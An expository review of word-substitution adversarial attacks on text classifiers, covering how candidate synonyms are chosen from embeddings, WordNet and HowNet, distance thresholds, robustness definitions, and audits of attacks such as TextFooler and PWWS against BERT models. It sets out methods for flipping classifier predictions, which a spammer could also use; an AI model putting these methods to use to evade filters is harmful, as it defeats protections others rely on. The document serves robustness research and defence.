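# How Replacing a Single Word Changes the Predictions of Text Classifiers

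## What a word-substitution test is

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into fixed classes, such as positive and negative for reviews or spam and not spam for emails. A word-substitution test takes a text that the classifier sorts correctly, replaces one or more words with close alternatives, and runs the classifier again. If the new word means the same as the old one, the predicted class should stay the same, but sometimes it changes. A change of predicted class is called a flip. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a sentiment classifier built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The classifier rated "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence, but with "spotless" in place of "perfect", it rated the sentence negative with 100% confidence.

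Researchers care about flips partly for security, since a spammer can make the same swaps on purpose. Flips also help researchers diagnose classifiers, because a flip between synonyms suggests that the prediction depended on a particular word and not on the sentence's meaning.

### From words to a class

Neural networks compute with numbers, so a classifier must first turn the text into numbers. *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) describes a small movie-review classifier that does this with a dictionary. The dictionary gives each of 10,000 frequent words an integer key, and one extra key stands for every other word. Each key maps to a vector of 128 numbers. A recurrent network processes the vectors in order and produces a representation at each position. The next layer averages these representations, and a last layer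 turns the average into one probability per class. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability.

The margin is the gap between the highest score and the next highest, and a substitution flips the prediction when it moves the scores enough to close that gap. The winning score need not be high. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, attacked a classifier that judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. The first sentence said that a runner in purple strives for the finish line, and the classifier predicted with 86% confidence that the second, "A runner wants to head for the finish line", follows. Replacing "runner" with "racer" in the second sentence changed the prediction to "contradiction", with a score of only 43%. The other two classes shared the remaining 57%, so the new margin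 was at most 14.5 points.

How much replacing one word can change a classifier's scores depends on the network. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) trains models on movie reviews, the simplest of which first averages the word vectors. Replacing one word in a text of L words then shifts the average by the difference between the two words' vectors, divided by L. The shift is a ninth of that difference in a nine-word sentence and less than a hundredth of it in a long review. In networks that process words in order or let them interact, the effect of a replacement doesn't follow such a simple formula.

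BERT and its successors split text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually a single token, while a rare word becomes several pieces, or subwords. Most substitution studies still replace whole words, because whole words have synonyms, and then let the model split the result. A one-word replacement can therefore change several tokens. Some studies instead draw replacements from a model's token vocabulary, which supplies far more options, including fragments that are not words. Mixing up the two units causes errors. Morris and colleagues mention attacks on text that had already been split, which turned "aren't" into "aren'too".

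### Close words in an embedding

The table that maps words to vectors is a word embedding. Training arranges it so that words with similar surroundings get similar vectors, which gives a test a cheap source of alternatives: take a word and look up its nearest neighbours. Cosine similarity measures nearness by the angle between two vectors,

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

and equals 1 when they point the same way. Cosine distance is 1 − cos(u, v). Euclidean distance is the straight-line length ‖u − v‖. For vectors of length one, ‖u − v‖² = 2(1 − cos(u, v)), so a cosine similarity of 0.8 corresponds to a Euclidean distance of about 0.63. For vectors of other lengths there is no fixed conversion. Whichever measure a study uses, it has to pick a distance threshold, d_max, beyond which a word no longer counts as a neighbour.

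Words that appear in similar contexts can still differ in meaning. People write about expensive hotels and inexpensive hotels in nearly the same sentences, so training gives the two adjectives nearly the same vector. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) lists neighbours from GloVe, a widely used set of ready-made vectors. The list for "east" begins with "west", "north" and "south", and the list for "expensive" includes "cheaper" and "inexpensive". A sentiment test that took substitutes from such lists could replace a positive word with a negative one, then count the classifier's correct change of prediction as a mistake.

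Counter-fitting, the repair that Mrkšić and colleagues propose, adjusts finished word vectors to minimise a sum of penalties. If d is the new cosine distance between two words, each listed antonym pair adds a penalty of max(0, 1 − d), which falls to zero once the vectors are at right angles. Each listed synonym pair adds a penalty of d, which pulls the two words together. To preserve the rest of the original arrangement, there is also a penalty when words that started as close neighbours move apart. The lists held 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs, for a vocabulary of 76,427 words.

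Moving a word also moves its neighbours, so the effect spreads beyond the listed pairs. The procedure raised GloVe's agreement with human rankings of word similarity from 0.41 to 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement. The neighbours of "east" are now "eastward", "eastern" and "easterly". But the neighbours of "British" now include "London" and "BBC", so the method seems better at removing opposites than at removing words that merely share a topic.

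Six of the sixteen attacks that Morris and colleagues catalogue choose replacements that are close to the original word in a set of counter-fitted vectors. The classifier under test normally has its own vectors, and the two words may not be close in those.

### Dictionaries of senses

These embeddings also have one vector per spelling, even when a word has several meanings, so a replacement can match the wrong meaning. *Adversarial Examples for Natural Language Classification Problems* (2018) gives an example in which "filming" replaced "shooting" in a headline about a claim of responsibility for a shooting. Candidates can also come from databases that list each meaning of a word separately.

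WordNet is the standard source of synonyms for English. Miller (1995), in *WordNet*, treats a word as a form paired with a sense, and represents each sense by a synset, the set of synonyms that share it. The noun "leaf" has three senses. It shares a synset with "leafage" and "foliage" when it means part of a plant, and with "folio" when it means a sheet of paper. It has no synonym when it means the hinged part of a table, so a test that preserves the sense has no substitute for it. When Miller wrote, only about 40% of the words in WordNet had any synonym, and about 17% had more than one sense. WordNet also leaves out prepositions, pronouns and determiners.

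HowNet labels each sense of more than 100,000 English and Chinese words using about 2,000 sememes, or small units of meaning, instead of grouping words into synonym sets. *Improving Sequence Modeling Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks via Sememes* (2019) illustrates this with "cardinal", which has the single label "important" in one sense and the labels "human", "religion", "official" and "ProperName" in the other. In *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019) allow one word to replace another if they have the same part of speech and any sense of the first has the same labels as any sense of the second. They get more substitutes this way than from WordNet, which has no synonyms for many words. However, the labels can be coarse, so any other adjective whose only label is "important" would qualify as a replacement for "cardinal".

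Neither database shows which sense a word has in a given sentence. Miller describes this as a goal WordNet has not met, and Zang and colleagues' rule requires only a match on any sense. Finding a matched-sense synonym, one that fits the word's meaning in the sentence, takes a further step.

### The four parts of a test

Morris and colleagues break every attack of this kind into four parts, and a flip rate is hard to interpret without knowing all four. The candidate set contains the possible replacements for each original word. Constraints then remove unsuitable candidates, and a word that passes them all is an admissible substitute. The search method determines which admissible substitutes the test tries and in what order. The success criterion defines which classifier response counts as a hit.

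The "spotless" flip came from TextFooler, an attack by Jin and colleagues. It draws candidate replacements from counter-fitted word vectors. Each replacement must be close to the original word in the embedding space and have the same part of speech, and the new sentence must score as highly similar to the old one under a separate sentence-encoding model. TextFooler does not replace function words such as "the". It ranks the other words by their importance to the prediction and tries replacing them in that order. The attack succeeds if the classifier predicts any wrong class.

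Other criteria are stricter. The attack in *Adversarial Examples for Natural Language Classification Problems* continued until the wrong class reached a score of 0.7, rather than stopping as soon as the predicted class changed.

The number of words that a test may replace at once is its substitution budget, b. The search method matters less when b = 1, because a computer can run the classifier on every altered review. For example, a 234-word review with eight admissible substitutes for each word has 234 × 8 = 1,872 altered versions. If an exhaustive search of these finds no flip, there is none. Without a limit on b, Jia and colleagues count a median of 10³¹ variants per review under their own constraints. No search can cover that many, so failing to find a flip proves little.

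### Robustness over a set

That last remark contains the definition of robustness. Jia and colleagues write S(x, i) for the set of words allowed at position i of a text x, with the original word among them. A classifier f is robust at x, whose correct class is y, if

f(x̃) = y for every x̃ such that x̃ᵢ ∈ S(x, i) at each position i.

In a single-substitution test, the altered text x̃ differs from the original text x in at most one place. Robust accuracy is the share of test texts for which the classifier's prediction is correct and no allowed substitution changes it. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts for which a search finds a substitution that changes the prediction.

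A prediction is robust in this sense only if it stays correct for every allowed substitute, so robustness is undefined until S is specified. If S(x, i) contains only the original word, every correct prediction is robust. If it contains the whole dictionary, a useful sentiment classifier must fail, because some substitutions should change the label. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) notes that changing "good" to "bad" in "this was a good movie" is one of these. Adding words to S can lower robust accuracy or leave it unchanged, but can never raise it. Two studies that choose S differently can therefore report very different robustness for the same classifier and both be correct.

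The set of allowed substitutes must also be based on the original sentence. Alzantot and colleagues looked up neighbours of the current, already altered text, so a word could be replaced repeatedly and drift from its original meaning. Jia and colleagues showed how far this drift can go by linking every word to its neighbours, then to its neighbours' neighbours, and so on. This put 19,122 words of a 50,000-word vocabulary in one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Their test fixes S(x, i) in advance and forbids repeated replacement, but it still flipped predictions with substitutions as slight as "found" to "discovered".

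### The datasets

Most of the measurements come from a handful of English collections:

- IMDB holds movie reviews with a positive or negative label, 25,000 for training and 25,000 for testing, at an average of 234 words.
- SST, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, holds single sentences from movie reviews. The two-class version, SST-2, has 1,821 test sentences and averages 17 words.
- MR holds short positive and negative snippets of reviews from the website Rotten Tomatoes.
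- AG News holds news items in four equal classes (world, sports, business, and science and technology), with 120,000 for training and 7,600 for testing.
- SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, pairs a premise with a hypothesis that follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. Tests usually alter only the hypothesis, which is eight or nine words long.

Length cuts both ways here. A long review offers an attacker more positions to try, while a short hypothesis gives each word more weight.

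### From the first searches to 2018

Attacks on simple spam filters date from 2004 and 2005. For neural text classifiers, the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020) credits Papernot and colleagues with the first attack. They used the network's derivatives to search its 10,000-word dictionary for replacements that would push the score toward the wrong label. This fooled the classifier on every training review by changing about 9 words in 71. But the replacements didn't have to preserve meaning, and one altered review reads "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night". Classifying this as praise is a mistake, but it is little evidence of how the classifier handles synonyms.

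The next studies limited which replacement words could be used. In *Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples*, Samanta and Mehta (2017) ranked the words of a review by their contribution to the predicted class and replaced them in that order. For "good", they tried synonyms such as "nice" and "decent", and typing errors that are also words, such as "god". Ebrahimi and colleagues required each replacement to have a cosine similarity above 0.8 to the original word and the same part of speech, and allowed one or two substitutions per sentence. They found substitutions that changed the predicted class for only 41 sentences, 2% of the SST test sentences that their classifier had labeled correctly.

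Many later tests copied the method of Alzantot and colleagues (2018). For each word to be replaced, they took up to eight counter-fitted neighbours within a Euclidean distance of 0.5 and kept the four that a language model ranked as most plausible in context. They then combined replacements with a genetic algorithm, which creates new variants from the most successful ones. The attack succeeded on 97% of IMDB reviews and 70% of SNLI pairs, changing an average of 14.7% and 23% of the words, respectively. When 20 volunteers labelled altered reviews, 92.3% of their answers matched the original sentiment. The attack could change many words in each text, so its success rates don't apply to single-word replacements.

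A single replacement is still the natural starting point. The attack in *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) first replaces one word with a synonym from WordNet, and replaces more only if the prediction has not reversed.

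## How many neighbours a word has in an embedding space

Most tests that take substitutes from an embedding follow the same recipe. Look up the word's vector, sort the rest of the vocabulary by distance from it, keep the k nearest words, and drop any that lie farther away than d_max. In symbols, the candidate set of a word w is

N(w) = {w′ : w′ is among the k words nearest to w, and d(w, w′) ≤ d_max}.

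Alzantot and colleagues set k to 8 and d_max to 0.5 in 2018, and papers from 2026 still use both numbers.

If m(w) words lie within d_max of w, then N(w) has min(k, m(w)) members. A word in a crowded part of the space therefore has k neighbours, while a word in a sparse part has only the m(w) words within d_max, and may have none. Without d_max, every word would have exactly k neighbours, and the eight words nearest to a rare surname would count as its substitutes, however far away they were.

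Whether a word has any neighbours depends only on d_max. Raising k from 8 to 50 lengthens the lists that were already full but adds nothing to empty ones.

Alzantot and colleagues also used m(w) to choose which word to replace. They picked words at random with probability proportional to m(w), so a word with twenty close neighbours was ten times as likely to be picked as a word with two. They never replaced common articles and prepositions such as "a" and "to". Their results therefore mostly concern words with many close neighbours.

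### One scale for the thresholds

Some studies state the limit as a maximum distance and others as a minimum cosine similarity. Counter-fitted vectors usually have length one, which makes a minimum cosine similarity of c equivalent to a maximum distance of √(2(1 − c)). Alzantot and colleagues tried both measures and saw no noticeable improvement from cosine similarity. It can't improve the results when vectors have length one, because both measures put the neighbours in the same order.

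Jin and colleagues describe much longer lists for TextFooler in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019). They take up to 50 neighbours with a cosine of at least 0.7, or a distance of at most 0.77. They chose these values by experiment, and note that allowing more neighbours or a lower cosine gives more varied candidates but less similar sentences. According to a comment in the source code of TextAttack, a software library that reimplements published attacks, the program they released uses a minimum cosine of 0.5, or a maximum distance of 1.0.

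In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) built TFAdjusted, a stricter variant of TextFooler. They asked people whether replacing one word with another generally preserves the meaning of a sentence, and used the answers to set a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9 between the two words' vectors, which corresponds to a maximum distance of 0.45.

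Alzantot and colleagues' limit of 0.5 probably applied to the squared Euclidean distance, which makes the limit on the distance itself about 0.71. Morris and colleagues give the attack's cosine threshold as 0.75, which fits only if 0.5 is the squared distance, since 2(1 − 0.75) = 0.5. The code of TextAttack's *Faster Alzantot Genetic Algorithm* also applies 0.5 to the squared distance, although a comment just above calls it a Euclidean distance. An unsquared distance of 0.5 would correspond to a cosine of 0.875, nearly as strict as TFAdjusted. Later papers that repeat "Euclidean distance 0.5" may therefore not all be using the same neighbourhood.

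| Setting | k | Minimum cosine | Maximum distance | Largest angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFAdjusted, Morris and colleagues | 50, as in TextFooler | 0.9 | 0.45 | 26° |
| Alzantot and colleagues, 0.5 read as a distance | 8 | 0.875 | 0.50 | 29° |
| Alzantot and colleagues, 0.5 read as a squared distance | 8 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 41° |
| TextFooler as described in *Is BERT Really Robust?* | 50 | 0.7 | 0.77 | 46° |
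| TextFooler's released program, according to TextAttack | 50 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 60° |

The number of extra words a wider angle admits depends on how densely the vocabulary fills the space around a given word. This density differs from word to word, so the change in the number of neighbours can't be calculated from the angles alone.

A distance limit also means little unless one knows which embedding space it applies to. In *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks*, Yang, Wang and He (2022) measured an average distance between words of 8.54 in ordinary GloVe vectors and 1.48 in BERT's input embedding. A limit of 0.5 would exclude almost every neighbour in ordinary GloVe. They applied that limit, with k = 8, to counter-fitted vectors, which have length one and so can be at most 2 apart. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) use the same limit and k to test a defence in *S-GBT*,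 but call the space GloVe. They presumably mean the counter-fitted version, since they take the setting from earlier work.

The choice of k has varied less openly. One defence, the Synonym Encoding Method (SEM), replaces every word with a code that it shares with its synonyms. Its developers tested it with k = 4, but it held up less well than they had reported when Yang and colleagues retested it with k = 8. OpenAttack, another library of attacks, defaults to 50 neighbours and a distance limit of 0.5. The default limit stays at 0.5 when a user switches from Euclidean to cosine distance, which widens the neighbourhood from 29° to 60° for vectors of length one.

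A threshold can also filter candidates that come from elsewhere. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) compares four attacks after adding a minimum cosine between the old and new words. TextFooler performed much better than the other three, at least before any defence. The paper attributes this to TextFooler already having such a limit and being the only attack to take its candidates from the counter-fitted embedding used to calculate the cosine. The other attacks could use only those words from their own sources that were also close to the original word in that embedding.

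### Half the vocabulary has no neighbours

Jia and colleagues applied Alzantot and colleagues' rule to a vocabulary of 50,000 words and found that 24,389 of them (49%) had no neighbours. Only a larger d_max could have given those words neighbours, whatever the value of k.

The other 25,611 words had between one and eight neighbours each. Even if they all had eight, the average over the 50,000-word vocabulary would be 4.1. The median is probably much lower. The number of words with no neighbours is just 611 short of half the vocabulary, so the median is at least one, and it is exactly one if at least 612 words have a single neighbour, which seems very likely. A typical word therefore has one close alternative or none.

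Jia and colleagues do not break the counts down by frequency or part of speech. Names and technical terms probably make up a good part of the words without neighbours, because counter-fitting pulls listed synonyms together and surnames, for example, have no synonyms.

The words that attacks exclude by hand only partly show which parts of speech have few neighbours. TextFooler never replaces the words on a fixed list, wherever they lie in the embedding. As TextAttack reproduces it, the list covers pronouns, prepositions and auxiliary verbs, but also "not", "never", "nothing", "most" and "least". Many such words do have neighbours in the embedding. The attack that Jia and colleagues ran replaced "now", "just" and "through", which are all on TextFooler's list, with "currently", "only" and "throughout". It also turned "how the did it", a reviewer's slip for "how they did it", into "how the am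 it". Function words fill so many positions in a text that including or excluding them changes the number of alternatives a good deal.

### Neighbours of neighbours

A simple way to make a classifier robust to replacing words with their neighbours is to represent every word and its neighbours by one shared vector. Such a replacement would then leave the classifier's input unchanged, so it could not change the prediction. Jia and colleagues considered this approach and worked out how it would affect the vocabulary.

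The trouble is that nearness is not transitive. If b lies within d_max of a, and c lies within d_max of b, the triangle inequality guarantees only that

d(a, c) ≤ d(a, b) + d(b, c) ≤ 2 d_max.

Two words, a and c, can both be neighbours of a third word, b, yet be too far apart to be neighbours of each other. Giving all neighbours the same vector still merges a and c, because each shares a vector with b. It therefore merges all words linked by a chain of neighbours, however long the chain.

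A short chain of neighbours can connect two antonyms. Counter-fitting pushes antonyms only as far as a right angle, which four links can cross if each spans up to 29°, or three if each spans up to 41°. "Good" and "bad" can therefore be well apart and still belong to the same group if there are words in between to link them.

Words with several meanings naturally link words that are not synonyms of each other. The attack by Jia and colleagues replaced "bad" with "wicked", which can also mean excellent in informal English. Yang and colleagues cite "substantial", which belongs to two sets of synonyms. The other words in one set are related to those in the other but not really synonymous with them.

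Jia and colleagues followed the chains and found one class of 19,122 words, 38% of the vocabulary, that contains both "excellent" and "terrible". The 24,389 words without neighbours stayed on their own, and the remaining 6,489 words, or 13%, formed smaller classes of two or more.

This coding gives "excellent" and "terrible" the same symbol, so a sentiment classifier that uses it cannot distinguish them. It can perfectly distinguish only the words that had no close alternatives before merging. The loss looks bearable by a simple count of codes, because the 6,489 words form at most 3,244 classes and merging could leave as many as 1 + 24,389 + 3,244 = 27,634 distinct codes.

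SEM avoids the giant class by giving each word a single code, which cuts some of the links. "Substantial" then stays with one of its two sets and loses its connection to the other. In Yang and colleagues' tests, a convolutional network's accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews fell only slightly, from 89.7% to 87.6%. However, the guarantee no longer covers every pair of neighbours, because two neighbours on either side of a cut still have different codes.

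Yang and colleagues adjust the distances between words instead of assigning codes. After their training, "substantial" lay at an average distance of 0.0004 from the words in one of its synonym sets, 3.85 from those in the other, and 6.69 from those in an unrelated set. They also tried pulling synonyms together without pushing other words away. This gave the lowest accuracy on unaltered text, which they suggest is because words with several meanings pull all their different synonyms together.

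The chains also mean that no useful classifier can keep its prediction under every allowed replacement in every text. If we put each word in a chain of neighbours from "good" to "bad" into "a ___ film", a useful classifier gives different labels to the two ends, so its label must change between two adjacent words somewhere along the chain. The rule allows the replacement between those two words in at least one direction, though perhaps not both, since a word can be among another's eight nearest without the reverse being true. Some of the sentences in the middle will be odd, and people might disagree about their sentiment, so a change of label there need not be a mistake. A language-model filter may also remove some of the links.

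### From the vocabulary to a review

If about half the vocabulary has no neighbours, the 10³¹ variants of the median IMDB review may seem surprising. They come from multiplication. A text in which position i has |S(x, i)| options, the original word included, has

|S(x, 1)| × |S(x, 2)| × … × |S(x, L)|

variants. Averages of the length of an IMDB review run from 229 to 234 words. With 231 words, 10³¹ variants correspond to a geometric mean of 10^(31/231), or about 1.36 options per position. Most positions could have no substitute at all. Nine options at each of 33 positions, and one everywhere else, would be enough, since 9³³ is about 3 × 10³¹.

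The rule limits how the options can be spread across positions. No position has more than nine options, so at least 33 positions must be able to change. Each position that can change has at least two options, so there can be at most 103 of them, because 2¹⁰³ is about 10³¹, the total. These bounds are 14% and 45% of the positions in a 231-word review. The large total therefore does not show that ordinary words have many alternatives, and the share of running text with a substitute may be no higher than the 51% of vocabulary entries that have a neighbour.

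When only one word is replaced, the numbers of substitutes for each word are added, not multiplied. The review with 10³¹ variants in all would have 103 variants at b = 1 if each replaceable word had one substitute, about 260 if each had eight, and a number in between for any mixture. This is far fewer than the 1,872 that a 234-word review would have if every word had eight substitutes.

These estimates are rough because the median count and the average length may come from different reviews, and a few very long reviews pull the average up. If the median review had 180 words, the geometric mean would be 1.49 options per position instead of 1.36. The range for single replacements would stay the same, because it depends only on the median count of 10³¹ and the limit of nine options.

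The largest count that Jia and colleagues report for any review is 10²⁷¹. The same calculation shows that this review has at least 284 open positions and between about 900 and 2,270 single replacements. The exponent grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text, so an extremely long review has an enormous count even if its words have no more neighbours than usual.

It matters which filters these totals assume. Jia and colleagues count variants built from the sets S(x, i), and their appendix defines S(x, i) as the neighbours that also pass a language model. The model compares the probability of the passage with the original word and with the substitute, looking at six words on each side. A substitute passes if

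log P(passage with substitute) ≥ log P(original passage) − 5.

With natural logarithms, a substitute may make the passage up to e⁵, or about 148, times less probable. This test is lenient and does not fix how many substitutes pass. Alzantot and colleagues kept only the four most plausible of their eight neighbours and looked at just one word on each side. By the appendix's definition, 10³¹ is the total after filtering, although the paper does not state this where it gives the figure. Its models were trained on all the neighbours, without the filter, and the corresponding total can only be as large or larger.

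On IMDB, Jia and colleagues delete every word outside the 50,000-word vocabulary before the classifier receives the review. These words have no neighbours and so cannot be substituted, and a model trained to resist substitutions would otherwise learn to rely on them. Deleting them does not change the number of variants, since each contributes a factor of one. But it leaves fewer than 231 words, so the geometric mean per remaining position is somewhat higher than 1.36.

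### Sets from a paraphrase database

The counts differ when the candidates come from a list of pairs. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) took synonyms from PPDB, a database of paraphrases, and kept those with the same fine-grained part of speech, which distinguishes, for instance, singular from plural nouns. Embedding neighbours often differ in this way. For example, swapping "film" for "films" passes even TFAdjusted's cosine limit of 0.9. PPDB and counter-fitted embeddings are not independent sources, however, because counter-fitting uses pairs from PPDB.

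Huang and colleagues report the largest number of versions that any SST test sentence has when up to b words, or up to b characters, may change. Their character test allows one typing error per character, pressing a neighbouring key instead.

| Largest number of versions of an SST sentence | b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing words | 49 | 674 | 5,136 |
| Replacing characters | 206 | 21,116 | 1,436,026 |

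The totals in the table include the unaltered sentence, as the character counts show. A sentence with 205 characters open to change has 1 + 205 = 206 versions at b = 1 and 1 + 205 + (205 × 204)/2 = 21,116 at b = 2, which match the table exactly. The word-level maximum of 49 therefore means that no SST sentence has more than 48 substitutes.

Those 48 substitutes cannot all belong to different words. If they did, there would be (48 × 47)/2 = 1,128 ways to replace two words, and the total at b = 2 would exceed the reported maximum of 674. In fact the sentence can have at most 674 − 49 = 625 such pairs. Write nᵢ for the number of substitutes at position i. Then

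Σnᵢ² = (Σnᵢ)² − 2 × (number of pairs) ≥ 48² − 2 × 625 = 1,054.

The sum of squares, 1,054, is at most 48 times the largest nᵢ, so at least one word in the sentence has about 22 or more substitutes. The paraphrase database has no limit like the one of eight neighbours, so a single word can account for nearly half of a sentence's substitutes. With a limit of eight, a sentence would need at least six replaceable words to have 48 substitutes.

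Sets of this size are small enough to search completely. Huang and colleagues ran their classifiers on every variant of the SST test sentences with up to five replaced words. At six, there were too many variants. With typing errors, they had to stop at three.

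## How many alternatives remain when the word sense must match

Neither embedding neighbours nor paraphrase pairs take the sentence into account, so both can supply a word that fits a different meaning of the original. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) gives the example of a movie review that reads "I highly recommend it". WordNet defines this sense of "recommend" as "express a good opinion of", and its only synonym in that sense is "commend". When a travel agent recommends staying at home, the verb means "push for something", and its synonyms are "urge" and "advocate". A program that looks up "recommend" without choosing a sense gets all three words, so it could change the review to "I highly urge it", which is not what the reviewer meant.

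Write syn(w, s) for the synonyms of a word w in its sense s. A lookup that ignores senses gives the union over all of them,

S(w) = syn(w, s₁) ∪ syn(w, s₂) ∪ …

The matched-sense synonyms of the word at position i of a text x are only

M(x, i) = syn(xᵢ, s*),

where s* is the sense that xᵢ has in x. For "recommend" in the review, S has three members and M has one. To find M, a program must first work out s*, a task called word sense disambiguation. Attacks that use WordNet have generally skipped this step.

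### Swaps from WordNet

Chiang and Lee measured the effect on PWWS, a WordNet attack that Ren and colleagues published in 2019. They used a public collection of successful PWWS attacks on a BERT classifier for AG News, which contains 4,140 altered news items with 26,600 replaced words, or about six per item. A program first set aside replacements that were inflected or derived forms of the original word, such as "recommendation" for "recommend". For the rest, it used NLTK, a Python toolkit for language processing, to pick a sense for the original word, then checked whether the replacement was a synonym in that sense or only in another.

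Only 5,398 replacements (20.2%) matched the sense of the original word, while 20,055 (75.4%) were synonyms in another sense. Another 3.8% were inflected or derived forms. The attack turned the headline "Ky. Company Wins Grant to Study Peptides" into "Ky. Company profits yield to bailiwick Peptides". Each new word is a synonym of the old one in some sense. For example, "study" and "bailiwick" can both mean a field of knowledge. In a story about a poisoned politician, the attack replaced "blood" with "lineage" in a sentence about a scientist who had analysed his blood.

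An appendix divides the same 26,600 replacements differently, with 16.2% matched, 73.2% mismatched and 6.7% neither synonyms nor forms of the original word. That last group is odd because the paper describes PWWS as taking its replacements from WordNet. The sorting program may have missed some synonyms. For attacks on three other classifiers, the appendix gives matched shares between 15.7% and 16.8%, so the true share under this method of counting is probably between a sixth and a fifth.

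These replacements come from successful attacks and are only some of the candidates WordNet offered. A search for damaging words might favour words with the wrong sense, because they change the text more. The share of words that match the original sense could therefore be higher among all the candidates than among these replacements.

### Thirty candidates per word

The second audit covers whole candidate lists. Chiang and Lee took AG News items that TextFooler had altered and drew up three lists of 30 candidates for each word it had replaced. The first list contains the word's nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted embedding. The other two contain the most probable words for that position according to BERT, which was trained partly by filling in hidden words. The second list is made with the original word hidden, and the third with it visible, which is meant to keep the candidates closer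 to the original meaning.

| Average number among 30 candidates | Counter-fitted neighbours | BERT, word hidden | BERT, word visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms in the matching sense | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Synonyms in another sense | 1.01 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Antonyms | 0 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Inflected or derived forms | 1.55 | 0.57 | 1.19 |
| None of these | 27.22 | 28.93 | 27.99 |

Because the average is 0.22, at most 22% of the words had even one matched-sense synonym among their 30 neighbours. For BERT's lists, the corresponding limits are 8% and 14%. A shorter list can't raise these figures. For the same words, the k = 8 of Alzantot and colleagues would give an average of 0.22 or less, because the eight nearest neighbours are among the nearest 30. The embedding lists average a full 30 entries, so they seem to have had no distance threshold. A threshold would presumably have removed some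 of the 27.22 unclassified neighbours.

TextFooler's actual replacements have almost the same make-up as the embedding lists. Of its 49,510 replacements in attacks on the BERT classifier, 0.8% were matched-sense synonyms (0.7% in the lists), 3.3% were synonyms in another sense (3.4%), 5.0% were forms of the original word (5.2%) and 90.9% were none of these (90.7%). The search therefore doesn't seem to have favoured synonyms in the wrong sense, at least in this attack.

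The automatic choice of a sense is a weak point of both audits. NLTK's built-in method, the Lesk algorithm, picks the sense whose dictionary definition shares the most words with the sentence, and a short news item may share hardly any words with the right definition. The results hint at this problem. Of the synonyms in the embedding lists, 18% matched the sense (0.22 out of 1.23). BERT's lists should do better, because BERT's predictions depend on the sentence and embedding neighbours do not, but their shares are 18% and 19%. Perhaps BERT does not help find the right sense, or perhaps frequent errors in the sense labels hide any advantage it has.

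Inflection may cause a further undercount. The program reduces BERT's candidates to their dictionary forms before looking them up, so "defines" can count as a synonym of "sets". The paper describes this step only for BERT. If the program skipped it for the embedding lists, the neighbour "determine" could count as a synonym in the headline phrase "Team Sets Launch Date", but "determines", the form that fits the headline, could not.

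### Candidates that share HowNet labels

WordNet's lists of alternatives are short to begin with, and HowNet's labels give longer ones. Zang and colleagues require the replacement to have the same part of speech as the original word, and some sense s of the original to have the same set of labels as some sense s′ of the replacement, L(s) = L(s′). Like a WordNet lookup, this rule can match a sense other than the one used in the sentence. The attack replaces only content words (mostly nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) and gives each replacement the original word's inflection.

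| Average number of substitutes | IMDB | SST-2 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding neighbours, with a language-model filter | 3.44 | 3.27 | 3.42 |
| WordNet synonyms | 3.55 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Words with identical HowNet labels | 13.92 | 10.97 | 12.87 |

HowNet supplies about four times as many substitutes as either alternative, but all three counts can include substitutes that don't match the word's sense. If only a fifth of WordNet's synonyms match, as in the PWWS audit, its roughly three substitutes per word fall to between 0.6 and 0.7. This estimate is rough because it applies a share measured on news items to other kinds of text. The averages may also exclude words with no substitutes, in which case the figure for a typical word would be even lower.

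Zang and colleagues illustrate the quality of the substitutes with a sentence from SST-2 in which a woman breaks a pie dish. WordNet has no synonym for "pie". The embedding supplies "tart", "pizza", "apple", "shoemaker", "cake" and "cheesecake". "Shoemaker" is presumably there because a cobbler can be either a fruit pie or a mender of shoes. HowNet supplies 63 words, including "cheese", "popcorn", "ham" and "chocolate". Zang and colleagues consider many of these appropriate, but although they name food, few would pass as synonyms of "pie". Replacing "pie" can also change the sense of "dish", since a ham dish is more likely to be a meal than a piece of crockery.

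Yang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Bigram and Unigram Based Text Attack via Adaptive Monotonic Heuristic Search*, deal with compounds by first checking whether a pair of adjacent words has synonyms as a unit. "High school" can then become "secondary school" instead of "tall school". For single words, however, their HowNet rule is looser. It requires only one shared label,

L(s) ∩ L(s′) ≠ ∅,

and they add WordNet's synonyms to the result. Under this rule, any noun with the label "human" could replace "cardinal" in its religious sense. In their own worked example, the candidate they select for "value" in "strategic value" is "love".

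Zang and colleagues collected some human evidence on the stricter rule by having crowd workers judge the sentiment of altered SST-2 sentences. For the HowNet attack, the intended label survived in 70.5% of examples against one classifier and 72.0% against another. The corresponding figures were 72.0% and 66.5% for the WordNet attack, and 65.5% and 74.5% for the embedding attack. None of the differences between attacks was statistically significant, but all the attacks scored well below the 90.0% for unaltered sentences. When the researchers loosened the embedding attack's limits to make it succeed more often, its scores dropped to 59.5% and 56.5%.

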